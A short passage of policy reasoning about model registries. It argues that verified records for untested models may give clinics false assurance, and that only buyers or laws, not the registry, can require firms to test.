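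A registry could also fill up with complete, verified records for models that nobody has tested. Clinics might then assume a model is safe because its record is verified, and be worse off than with no record. The registry can reduce this risk by showing "not tested" as prominently as a test result, but it can't make the firm run the tests. Only a buyer that refuses untested models, or a law that forbids them in high-stakes uses, can do that.
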